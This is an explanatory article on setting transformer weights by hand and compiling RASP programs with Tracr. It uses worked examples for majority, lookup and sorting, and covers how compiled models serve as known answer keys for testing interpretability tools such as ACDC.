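# Hand-built transformer weights and what training finds

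## Setting a transformer's weights by hand

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols, such as the words of a text, and computes an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer's computation depends on its weights, the numbers that its internal values are multiplied by or added to. Normally an optimiser sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them step by step to reduce the errors on training data. After that the weights stay fixed.

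A person can also choose a transformer's weights directly, without any training data, by working out which weights would carry out a known algorithm for a task such as looking up an entry in a list or adding two numbers. Researchers call the result a construction. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects the standard techniques, which were previously scattered across many papers with clashing notation. Compilers can do part of this work by translating programs into weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

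A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them or that a trained network with the same behaviour works the same way.

### The parts that can be programmed

The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in real models and single bits in the examples below. An embedding turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and a positional encoding adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Lin and Barcelo (2025) point out in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* that a transformer with neither positional encodings nor masking (explained below) gives the same answer to every reordering of its input. The original transformer used sines and cosines of the position. People who set weights by hand choose whatever encoding suits the algorithm, such as the position number i, its square, the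 fraction i/n for an input of length n, or a value that alternates between −1 and +1.

The vector at each position then passes through the layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it, and this running total is called the residual stream. The builder usually reserves separate slots in the vector for separate quantities. The network then resembles a simple program without loops, in which each layer fills one or more empty slots that every later layer can read.

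A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. Three weight matrices turn the vector at each position into a query q, a key k and a value v, and position i then collects values from all positions j as follows:

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) vⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The middle line is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Models that generate text add a mask so that each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

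The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It computes W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. Each entry of the vector ReLU(W₁x + b₁) is called a hidden unit. With enough hidden units, the layer can reproduce any function of one number whose graph is made of finitely many straight pieces joined end to end. It cannot jump suddenly from 0 to 1, but it can approximate the jump with a steep ramp. Real transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, but many hand-built constructions leave it out.

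### A majority vote on five bits

The majority task is to decide whether a string of bits has more 1s than 0s. For 1 1 0 1 0, which has three 1s and two 0s, the answer is yes. A single transformer layer can compute this. Each position has a vector with three slots: the bit, an empty slot for an average, and an empty slot for the answer. The order of the bits does not matter, so the positional encoding can be zero.

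Now set the query and key matrices to zero. Every score is 0, every exponential is 1, and each of the five positions gets a weight of 1/5. Let the value matrix copy the bit into the second slot. Attention then delivers

(1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 3/5

and the vector at the last position changes from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 3/5, 0).

The feed-forward layer compares this average, m, with 1/2. Two hidden units make the ramp:

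answer = 10 ReLU(m − 0.5) − 10 ReLU(m − 0.6)

At m = 0.6 the units hold 0.1 and 0, so the answer is 1. At m = 0.4 both hold 0, and the answer is 0. At m = 0.8 they hold 0.3 and 0.2, and the answer is again 1. The average of five bits is never strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, so it never falls on the sloping part of the ramp. The last position ends up as (0, 3/5, 1), and the output step reads off the 1. A mask would change nothing at that position, because it would still attend to the whole string, but the earlier positions would hold the running averages 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4.

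The ramp is fitted closely to length five. With 101 bits, the narrowest majority is 51 ones to 50 zeros, so the average is about 0.505 and the answer slot receives about 0.05 instead of 1. An output step that only checks for a positive number would still be right, but a later layer that needs a 0 or 1 would go wrong.

### From averaging to looking up

Attention that weights all visible positions equally, as above, is called uniform attention. Many algorithms instead need to fetch one item from one position, so theorists often assume hard attention. Unique-hard attention puts all the weight on a single highest-scoring position, for instance the leftmost if several tie, while average-hard attention splits the weight equally among the positions tied for the highest score. Real models use softmax, or soft attention. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft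 Attention* that its weights are never exactly 0 or 1 unless there is a mask or only one position.

The choice of attention function affects what a transformer can compute. Lin and Barcelo explain that unique-hard attention cannot express majority over all input lengths, whereas average-hard attention can. When all the scores tie, softmax and average-hard attention both weight every position equally, so the averaging step of the majority construction also works with ordinary softmax.

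To look up a bit by its position, a standard method stores each position j and its square j² in the positional encoding. To fetch the bit at position 3, the query is (3, 1) and the key at position j is (2j, −j²), so the score is 6j − j² (the weights can absorb the division by √d). Over five positions the scores are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5, so position 3 scores highest, as intended. But softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.01, 0.21, 0.56, 0.21 and 0.01. On the string 1 1 0 1 0, the lookup therefore returns 0.43, although the third bit is 0.

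Multiplying the query weights by ten changes the scores to 50, 80, 90, 80 and 50. Position 3 now gets more than 0.9999 of the weight, and the lookup returns about 0.0001. A feed-forward ramp running from 1/4 to 3/4 rounds that to exactly 0, but it could not have done the same with 0.43. Multiplying the scores by ten is the same as dividing them by a "temperature" of 0.1. In the limit of temperature zero, soft attention becomes average-hard attention, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) sets out.

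How large the weights must be depends on the gap γ between the best score and the runner-up. For n positions, the hard and soft attention weights differ by at most 2n·exp(−γ) in total, so a gap of log(8N) keeps the error in a looked-up bit below 1/4 for every length up to N. This gap is only about 9 for a thousand positions and about 16 for a million. The parabola's scores keep falling with distance from the peak, and for such scores Yang and colleagues prove a better bound on the error in a bit, 4·exp(−γ), which holds at any length.

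### Why numerical precision matters

Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, which can help a construction that uses attention for lookup, because soft attention becomes exactly hard once the small exponentials round to zero. But rounding can also break a construction that relies on averages, such as one that takes a majority vote. In a number format that keeps two decimals, 51/101 and 50/101 both become 0.50, so a narrow win and a narrow loss give the same result.

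For this reason theorists treat precision as a resource, like depth or width. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the common assumption that the number of bits grows in proportion to log n, which is enough to hold a count up to n. If the number of bits stays fixed, softmax transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, according to earlier work reported in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026). AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with constant depth and a size polynomial in n, and majority is not one of them. So whether a transformer can compute majority depends on the precision the theorist assumes. Neither answer conflicts with the five-bit example, because the theorems are about one network that has to work at every length.

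A related limit holds even with perfect arithmetic. Flipping one bit of the majority input moves the average by only 1/n. Yang and colleagues recall a more general result for transformers with soft attention, weights that do not depend on n, bounded positional encodings and position-wise layers of limited steepness. In these transformers, changing the symbol at one position changes the output at any other position by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. A module whose answers are 1/n apart therefore cannot supply the input to a module that needs them a fixed distance apart. Builders get round this by lowering the temperature as inputs get longer, rounding intermediate values, using layer normalisation to scale small differences up to a standard size, or letting the positional encodings grow without bound.

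### Four claims that are easy to run together

When someone writes that transformers "can do" majority, they may mean any of these:

- Suitable weights exist. Expressivity is the study of which functions some setting of the weights can compute.
- Training reaches weights with that behaviour. This is learnability, and it is always relative to a training procedure and an amount of data.
- The behaviour holds on longer or unusual inputs. Length generalisation means correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training.
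- The trained model uses the same mechanism, meaning the same internal steps, as the construction.

The construction above shows only that suitable weights exist. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) stress that training may fail to find such weights even when they exist. Their standard example is parity, the question of whether the number of 1s is odd or even, where suitable weights exist but training repeatedly fails to find them. By contrast, they found that transformers reliably learn majority.

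There is good but mixed evidence that transformers trained on majority generalize to longer inputs. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of 8 to 32 bits and tested them on up to 256. At least one model stayed above 90% accuracy, corrected for guessing, at every length tested, but this was the best result from 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding, with five random starts each. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) trained one-layer models without positional encodings on up to 51 bits and reported a mean score of 82.6% at about ten times that length. How a model is trained also matters, since Altabaa and colleagues found that pretrained language models failed majority at 128 bits when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

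Zhu and Chiang also offer a reason why longer votes are harder. The network has to distinguish (n − 1)/2 ones from (n + 1)/2 ones, and as fractions of n these counts get closer as n grows. In their one-layer model, the share of weight settings within fixed bounds that solve length n exactly shrinks in proportion to 1/(n log n). This share is only a guide to difficulty, because training does not draw weights evenly from the allowed range. In a variant with sine and cosine encodings, the share shrank much faster, but the trained models did about as well.

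Lookup is a clearer example of the gap between learning a task and extending it to longer inputs. Zhu and Chiang trained a one-layer model whose form matches the parabola recipe, so some choice of weights would solve the task exactly. The model learned to fetch the requested bit from strings of up to 51 bits. On strings of 511 bits, its mean accuracy was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A small error in one weight can cause this. To fetch position k, the recipe uses the score 2kj − j². Suppose training leaves a stray 0.0001 in the key matrix, so that the score becomes 2kj − j² + 0.0001kj². For every k up to 51, the highest score still falls on the right position, and no training example would reveal the error. But when k is 300, the highest score falls on position 309, because the stray term shifts the peak by an amount that grows with the square of k. Zhu and Chiang measured the corresponding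 combinations of weights in 100 trained models and found that models with smaller errors in them did better on unseen lengths. When they changed the architecture so that the error could grow only in proportion to k, accuracy at length 511 rose to 85%.

### Equal behaviour from different weights

None of these accuracy figures shows how a network computes its outputs. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different weights, or even different algorithms.

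Take weights first. In the majority construction, swap the two hidden units along with their outgoing weights, and the sum is the same. Or multiply everything going into the units by ten and divide everything coming out by ten:

answer = ReLU(10m − 5) − ReLU(10m − 6)

This is the same function, because ReLU(10z) is 10 ReLU(z). The attention weights can also vary without changing the function. If the query matrix is zero, the scores are zero whatever the key matrix contains. More generally, adding the same vector to every key shifts all of a given query's scores by the same amount, which softmax cancels. The slots of the residual stream can also be reordered, provided that every layer's weights are reordered to match. In all these cases, comparing a trained network with a construction number by number would show large differences, though the steps of the computation are the same.

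The steps themselves can differ too. Here is another transformer for majority on five bits. Five lookups bring the five bits, rounded to clean 0s and 1s, to the last position. The feed-forward layer has 32 hidden units, one for each possible string. The unit for 1 1 0 1 0 computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₄ − x₅ − 2)

which is 1 on exactly that string and 0 on the other 31. Sixteen of the strings have a majority of 1s, and their units get an outgoing weight of 1; the rest get 0. Yang and colleagues give this as a recipe in the *Cookbook* for any function of a fixed number of bits. Nothing in the network counts or averages. On all 32 strings of length five it agrees with the first construction.

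Longer inputs can reveal the difference. Given 1 1 1 0 0 0 0, the table uses only the first five bits and wrongly outputs yes, while the averaging network computes 3/7 and outputs no. But someone has to think to try such inputs, and two mechanisms may agree on them too. The *Cookbook* lists four ways to build a lookup. They encode positions differently and need different widths, but under hard attention all four return the same values at any length they were built for.

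A researcher can tell mechanisms apart only by looking inside the network or interfering with it. The first construction stores an average in a slot that the lookup table lacks. Changing that average from 3/5 to 2/5 before it reaches the feed-forward layer flips the answer from 1 to 0.

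## Compiling written programs into weights with RASP and Tracr

Choosing weights one at a time becomes laborious for any algorithm much longer than a majority vote. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language in which a person can write the algorithm before working out the matrices. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns RASP programs into matrices.

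### The language

In RASP every variable is a sequence with one entry per input position. Two variables exist from the start: `tokens` holds the input, and `indices` holds the positions, counted from 0. A program builds further variables with these operations:

- An element-wise operation computes a new entry at each position from the entries already there, as in `indices + 1`. Its counterpart in the transformer is the feed-forward layer.
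- `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as "less than". It returns a table of trues and falses, with a row for each query and a column for each key. Its counterpart is the pattern of attention weights.
- `aggregate` takes such a table and a sequence of values, and gives each position the average of the values marked true in its row. Attention does the same when it averages.

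Weiss and colleagues also provide `selector_width`, which counts the trues in each row and which they built from the other operations. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat a step as often as the input might require, as *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) explains. (RASP-L, from that paper, and C-RASP are restricted forms of the language, meant to pick out the programs that transformers learn in a way that carries over to longer inputs.)

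The following program sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number it counts how many others are smaller, and that count is the number's place in the sorted list.

```
smaller    = select(tokens, tokens, <)
target_pos = selector_width(smaller)
mover      = select(target_pos, indices, ==)
sorted     = aggregate(mover, tokens)
```

On the input 3 1 4 2, the first line produces this table, and the second line counts the trues:

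| Query | Key 3 | Key 1 | Key 4 | Key 2 | Trues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | F | T | F | T | 2 |
| 1 | F | F | F | F | 0 |
| 4 | T | T | F | T | 3 |
| 2 | F | T | F | F | 1 |

So `target_pos` is 2, 0, 3, 1. In the third line, each position selects the token whose target equals that position's index, so position 0 selects the 1, position 1 selects the 2, and so on. The last line moves each token to the position that selected it, and the output is 1 2 3 4.

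The program fails on repeated numbers. For the input 3 1 3 2, both 3s get the target 2 and no token gets the target 3, so the last position selects nothing and receives a default value such as 0. Weiss and colleagues' own sorting program avoids this by counting the earlier of two equal tokens as smaller.

### From the program to the matrices

Weiss and colleagues wrote software that computes how many layers and attention heads a program needs, but it doesn't produce the weights. (A head is one set of query, key and value matrices, and a layer can run several heads in parallel.) Tracr produces the weights too. To do so, it needs the set of possible tokens and the maximum input length in advance, for example tokens 1 to 4 and a maximum length of four.

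Tracr first works out which values each variable can take. Here `target_pos` can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. It then gives each value of each variable its own direction in the residual stream, which is known as one-hot encoding. At the first position of the input 3 1 4 2, the directions for "token is 3" and "index is 0" hold a 1, and the other token and index directions hold a 0. If the programmer marks a variable as numerical, Tracr instead stores it as a plain number in a single direction. Tracr also puts a beginning-of-sequence marker in front of every input.

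Each `select` becomes a query-key matrix. Lindner and colleagues work with a single matrix M, so that a query vector q gives a key vector k the score qᵀMk, and they split M into separate query and key matrices at the end. For "key is less than query", M has these entries on the token directions:

```
              key 1   key 2   key 3   key 4
query 1         0       0       0       0
query 2         1       0       0       0
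query 3         1       1       0       0
query 4         1       1       1       0
```

The matrix is the truth table of the comparison. Each vector has exactly one 1 among its token directions, so the multiplication selects one entry of the table.

Tracr makes two adjustments to turn these scores into usable attention. First, it gives the beginning-of-sequence marker a score of 1/2, lower than any selected token's score and higher than any unselected token's. The marker then receives the attention when a row of the RASP table is all false, since softmax weights must sum to 1. Second, Tracr multiplies all the scores by 100, the same low-temperature method that made the lookup in the previous section work. If a query selects one token, that token scores 100, the marker 50 and the rest 0, and the marker's share of the attention is about 2 × 10⁻²².

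Counting requires an extra step because attention averages values instead of summing them. For `selector_width`, Tracr gives the marker a score of 1, so that it always ties with the selected tokens, and sets the values to 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. If a query selects w tokens, the head outputs x = 1/(1 + w), which is the marker's attention weight. In the example, the outputs at the four positions are 1/3, 1, 1/4 and 1/2. The feed-forward layer then computes w = 1/x − 1 and recovers the counts 2, 0, 3 and 1.

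Only a few values of x can occur, so a feed-forward layer of the kind described earlier needs to compute 1/x only at those values, although it could not do so exactly over a whole range. The hidden units sort x into buckets around those values, and the outgoing weights assign each bucket its answer. When the input is one-hot, the layer is a lookup table with an entry for each value. A function of two one-hot variables needs an entry for each pair of values, and a hidden unit of the form ReLU(a + b − 1) is active for only one pair, as in the five-bit table of the previous section.

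The second `select` checks whether indices equal targets, so its matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The value matrix copies the token directions into a new set of output directions, which then hold the sorted list.

Finally, Tracr assigns the operations to layers. It finds the longest chain of steps leading to each operation, which sets an upper limit on the layer the operation needs, and then merges steps that can run in parallel. The resulting network is always correct but not always as small as possible. Attention and feed-forward layers have to alternate, so some may do nothing. The sorting program, for example, compiles to an attention layer, a feed-forward layer, a second attention layer and a feed-forward layer that does nothing.

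### What the compiler leaves out

Lindner and colleagues removed layer normalisation from their transformer. With normalisation, a stored number such as 1/3 would change depending on what the other slots held. Yang and colleagues describe a partial remedy in the *Cookbook*: store every number alongside its negative. The vector's average is then zero, so normalisation can only multiply all the slots by the same factor.

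Other differences from current models are harder to remove. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) points out that Tracr relies on bias terms in the feed-forward layers and on position directions in the residual stream. Many recent models have no such biases and encode position by rotating the queries and keys.

The compiler is also wasteful. It reserves each variable's directions in every layer, even if only one layer uses them, and nearly all the entries in its matrices are zero. The tables grow quickly too. A function of two variables with 100 values each needs 10,000 entries, and comparing tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes a matrix with 2.5 billion entries. Although the sorting program works for any length, each compiled copy works only up to a maximum length chosen in advance.

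Some RASP programs do not compile as written. RASP lets a programmer join two selectors with "and" or "or", but adding the two selectors' weight matrices works only for "and". The sum gives a score of 2 to keys that satisfy both conditions, 1 to keys that satisfy one and 0 to the rest. After multiplication by 100, the keys that score 2 take nearly all the attention, whereas "or" should give keys that satisfy just one condition an equal share. Lindner and colleagues proved that no other matrix does better when the two conditions read separate variables, except for conditions of a very restricted form. The programmer can avoid the problem by first combining variables into pairs, but this multiplies the number of directions. To handle repeated numbers in the sorting program, Lindner and colleagues instead add a small multiple of the index to each number, which breaks the ties.

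A RASP selector either selects a key or does not, and a RASP program returns one definite answer. Language models instead return probabilities, and many of their known components work by slightly raising or lowering a word's probability. *ALTA* (2024), a later compiler for transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer, does not support probabilistic outputs either.

By 2026, language models could do some of this work without a compiler. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes frontier models that wrote the weights of a small game-playing network from the game's description and source code. According to their design notes, the models decided what each hidden unit should compute and then set its weights. The weights also look hand-built, with only 815 of 20,486 non-zero in one network. The same models scored higher when they wrote ordinary programs instead.

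### Compressing a compiled model

Trained networks don't usually give each variable its own direction. They seem to store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Lindner and colleagues wanted to see whether a compiled model would do this if they used gradient descent to compress it into fewer dimensions.

A single trainable matrix connected the layers to a smaller residual stream. Every layer wrote to the stream through this matrix and read from it through the transpose. All the other weights stayed frozen. The training loss penalized wrong outputs and any departure from the original model's vectors at each layer. The second penalty was meant to make the compressed model keep the original computation.

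Their first program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", which is the running average from the majority vote. On the input x a c x, it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model uses 14 dimensions, and the compressed one did about as well with six. The researchers knew what each of the 14 directions meant, so they could see how a version with eight dimensions represented them. The directions for the token "x", the flag marking an "x" and the running fraction, which the program depends on, mostly kept a dimension each. The directions for the tokens a, b and c, which the program never uses, were gone. The position directions overlapped, and the directions for the token "x" and its flag, which carry nearly the same information, partly overlapped too. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions with the most variation, did not separate the useful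 directions from the useless ones this way.

The compressed model of the sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but its vectors did not match those of the original. The average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) stayed near 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable `target_pos`. The original stores it as a one-hot vector, with a direction for each possible place in the list. The compressed model seems to store it as a single number whose size gives the place.

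This happened even though only one matrix could change and the loss penalised this kind of change. The model probably still carries out the same steps, since it appears to compute a target position and use it to move the tokens. But the compiler's labels for the directions no longer describe the network, so a researcher using it as a known example would have to check it again.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, repeated the compression with a slightly different scheme and added models trained from scratch. They estimated how many features each network used from how its activity was spread over features extracted by a second network. Compiled and trained models both settled at about 12 features for reversing a sequence and 10 for sorting. The compiled reversal model had started with 45 dimensions, so most of them were redundant. When the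 researchers compressed the networks below those numbers, performance collapsed and superposition did not appear. They suggest that superposition requires features that are mostly inactive, whereas these tasks use most features on every input. The match between compiled and trained models is suggestive, but it doesn't show that they use the same features. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

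### Predicted attention and trained attention

Weiss and colleagues had already tested more directly whether a transformer trained on a task learns the same attention patterns as a RASP program written for that task. For each of eight tasks, they trained four transformers with the number of layers and heads that their program needed. Each transformer trained on 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens, with only the inputs and correct outputs provided. The researchers then compared the transformers' attention patterns with those of the programs. They also trained smaller transformers to find out whether the programs used more layers than necessary.

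| Task | Layers, heads | Best accuracy | Average with one layer fewer | Attention matches program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 2, 1 | 99.99% | 23.1% | Partly |
| Count each token's occurrences, with start marker | 1, 1 | 100% | – | Yes |
| The same, without start marker | 1, 2 | 99.97% | – | No |
| Count tokens that share a frequency | 2, 2 | 99.58% | 40.5% | No |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.96% | 99.0% | No |
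| List tokens by frequency | 3, 2 | 95.99% | 84.0% | No |
| Check brackets of one type | 2, 1 | 99.67% | 96.9% | No |
| Check brackets of two types | 3, 1 | 99.85% | 98.8% | No |

The programs predicted well how large a transformer each task needed. Removing a layer made most tasks harder and made reversal impossible. However, the programs' attention patterns matched those of the trained models in only one of eight cases, and partly matched in one other.

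The match was on counting occurrences. In the program, each position selects every copy of its own token plus the start marker, and the trained head showed the same pattern on the string "aabbaabb". The head could instead have attended to every position equally and collected the frequencies of all 26 letters, leaving the feed-forward layer to find the right one, so the match favours the program's way of gathering the information over this alternative. But an attention pattern shows only which positions a head reads from, not what the value matrix copies from them or how the feed-forward layer turns the result into a count. Weiss and colleagues compared the patterns by eye and did not alter the attention to see whether the output changed as expected from the program.

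The partial match on reversal shows how much can differ behind a correct answer. The program is:

```
opp_index = length - indices - 1
flip      = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
reverse   = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) traces a string-reversal program on the input "abcde". The length of the string is not available at the start, so the first attention layer averages the sequence 1 0 0 0 0 over all five positions, which gives 0.2 at each position. The feed-forward layer inverts this to get the length, 5, then subtracts the index and 1 at each position, which gives 4 3 2 1 0. In the second attention layer, each position copies the token at the index just computed, and the output is "edcba".

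In the trained model, the second head's attention ran along the opposite diagonal, as predicted. The first head favoured the last position instead of spreading its attention evenly. Weiss and colleagues concluded that the model had probably found another way to work out the length. It could have read the index of the last token, which is always the length minus 1.

On sorting, training found a different algorithm. Removing a layer barely hurt performance, which should not happen if the model has to count smaller tokens before moving tokens into place. The one-layer models attended fairly evenly to the whole input, and Weiss and colleagues think these models learned a bucket sort. Because the test used only 100 different tokens, a single averaging head can collect how often each one occurs, and the model can then use those frequencies to compute which token belongs at each position. The RASP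 program does not need a small alphabet, but the training data did not require an algorithm that general.

Compilers make it easy to produce such pairs on purpose. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses Tracr to compile two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". They agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of one to four letters but compute the answer differently. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two use counting to find duplicates. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each program, all at least 96% accurate, and compared their internal vectors with a similarity score in which 1 means that two models are indistinguishable by their vectors. Different sorting programs scored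 0.43 against each other on average, but only 0.01 against the counting programs.

Weiss and colleagues also tested whether a transformer could be trained to use their programs' attention patterns. For sorting and the two frequency tasks beyond simple counting, they added a penalty for departing from those patterns. All three models reached at least 99% accuracy and closely resembled the program. The mismatches in the table therefore do not mean that the programs were unlearnable. Without the penalty, training could reach other solutions, and nothing in it favoured the handwritten one.

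All these models were tested on strings no longer than those they had trained on. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, to swap the two letters, or to reverse the string. RASP programs for these tasks work at any length, but the trained models failed on strings only slightly longer than those in training. When copying and swapping, they usually got the beginning right and then stopped too early. This is partly because they generated their output token by token and had to predict where to stop, whereas a RASP program always returns as many tokens as it receives. The reversal models also failed on strings shorter than those in training, but they had only one layer, and the RASP program for reversal needs two.

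## Compiled models as answer keys for interpretability tools

Researchers who look for the mechanism inside a trained network usually can't check their answer, because nobody knows the mechanism in advance. With a compiled model, they know the mechanism because it is the program they gave the compiler. They can run an interpretability tool on the model and compare the result with the program. This is one of the uses Lindner and colleagues intended for Tracr.

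### Marking a circuit-discovery tool

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits. It treats the network as a graph. The nodes are the feed-forward layers and the attention heads (with separate query, key and value inputs), and edges connect each node to the later nodes that receive its output. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, testing one edge at a time. It overwrites the value an edge carries, runs the network, and deletes the edge if the output gets worse by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining edges are the proposed circuit.

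One test model was Tracr's running-fraction program, which returns 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 for the input a x b x. A feed-forward layer flags each x with a 1, and an attention head in the next layer averages the flags so far. Suppose ACDC tests the edge that carries the flags to the head by replacing its values with those from another input, x a x b. The head then receives 1 0 1 0 instead of 0 1 0 1, and the output becomes 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. Two of the four entries are wrong, so ACDC keeps the edge. ACDC deletes edges that the program doesn't use, because overwriting them doesn't change the output.

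The true circuit has 10 edges in this model and 15 in a compiled model that reverses lists. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with many thresholds and recorded what share of the true edges it kept and what share of the false ones. They summarised the results as the area under the resulting curve, which is 1 for a perfect separation of true from false edges and about 0.5 for guessing. (They joined the measured points in the least favourable way, so a tool that returns only a few different circuits can score below 0.5.)

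They also scored two older pruning methods. Subnetwork probing learns by gradient descent which components to switch off, and head importance ranks components by their gradients. They ran each tool with two kinds of replacement value, either values from another input or zeros. The table also includes two tasks on GPT-2 Small, an ordinary trained language model. For these tasks, the "true" edges are the ones human researchers had reported.

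| Model and task | Replacement | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: fraction of x | Other input | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Compiled: fraction of x | Zero | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Compiled: reverse a list | Other input | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Compiled: reverse a list | Zero | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2: choose the right name | Other input | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
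| GPT-2: choose the right name | Zero | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2: choose a later year | Other input | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2: choose a later year | Zero | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it recovered both compiled circuits exactly at every threshold above zero, but the same setting made it much worse on GPT-2. This is probably because an unused component in a compiled model already outputs zero, so overwriting its output with zero changes nothing. In a trained model, nearly every component has a nonzero output, and replacing it with zero gives later layers values they never normally receive.

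Replacement values taken from another input can't reveal an edge that carries the same value on every input. Conmy and colleagues had to scramble the position vectors in the replacement runs because ACDC otherwise missed every component that depended only on position.

### Are compiled weights a fair test?

A researcher who tuned ACDC only on compiled models would have chosen to replace ablated activations with zeros, which is the wrong setting for GPT-2. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *InterpBench* that a tool can exploit the structure of Tracr models without working well on trained networks. Most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, no features overlap, and the program uses only a small part of the available space. Compressing the residual stream, as Lindner and colleagues did, doesn't remove the problem, because components that were entirely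 zero stay in the model.

Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, accept that a tool that works on compiled models may fail on trained ones, but argue that a tool that can interpret trained transformers should also work on these simpler ones. That would make compiled models suitable for testing tools but not for developing them. The table above includes evidence against this argument. With values from another input, ACDC scored 0.87 and 0.85 on GPT-2 but 0.20 on the compiled list reverser. Unless the human-reported GPT-2 circuits are badly wrong, a tool can fail on a compiled model and still be useful on a trained one.

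Another problem was the shortage of compiled models, because RASP programs are slow to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer assembled 121 of them. GPT-4 wrote 49 correctly, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. Each program had to run without errors, match an equivalent Python function on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator and compile. The compiled transformer had to give the right outputs on the same inputs. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP operations, and the longest uses 43.

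### Training a network around a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues answered the objection by training new networks that look ordinary but have to use a known circuit. Their method, strict interchange intervention training, starts with a compiled model C and a new transformer T with random weights. T has up to four heads per layer, more than the program needs. The method matches each feed-forward layer that C uses with the one in the same layer of T, and each head that C uses with a randomly chosen head in the same layer of T. T's other components are spare.

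Training draws two inputs, a base b and a source s. Write C(b; V ← s) for the output of C on b when component V is overwritten with the value it has on s. Let V′ be V's partner in T, U a spare component of T, and y the correct answer for b. The training penalises three differences:

interchange loss = difference between C(b; V ← s) and T(b; V′ ← s)

strictness loss = difference between y and T(b; U ← s)

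behaviour loss = difference between y and T(b)

In the running-fraction example, with `a x b x` as the base and `x a x b` as the source, overwriting the flags in the compiled model changes the output to 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The interchange loss trains T to give the same output when its matched feed-forward layer is overwritten, even though that output is wrong for `a x b x`. The matched layer therefore has to carry the flags. For the strictness loss, a spare head is overwritten instead, and the output has to stay at the correct 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The behaviour loss is ordinary training on correct answers.

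Gupta and colleagues found that spare components still affected the output in networks trained with an earlier method, which left out the strictness loss, so the known circuit was not the whole mechanism. With the strictness loss, overwriting a spare component almost never changed the answer. In the 16 models they examined most closely, the largest effect came from overwriting a component in the running-fraction model, which changed 9% of the answers.

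Of the 86 models in the full collection, 85 implement RASP programs, 59 of them from TracrBench and 26 written with GPT-4's help. The last implements a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had reported in GPT-2 for choosing the right name to complete a sentence. For example, if John and Mary go shopping and Mary hands over some milk, the model should name John as the recipient. The RASP programs include counting tokens, removing repeats and flagging spam words, but many only apply a function such as a cube or a sine to each number separately. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, counted 163 components in 84 of the circuits, or about two per circuit, so most of the answer keys are very short.

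The resulting weights look more natural. For the running fraction, Gupta and colleagues used KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, to compare each model's weight distribution with that of a normally trained model. The divergence was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the new one. The circuits also seem harder to find. ACDC identified edges better in the new models than in the plain compiled ones on only 5 of the tasks compared.

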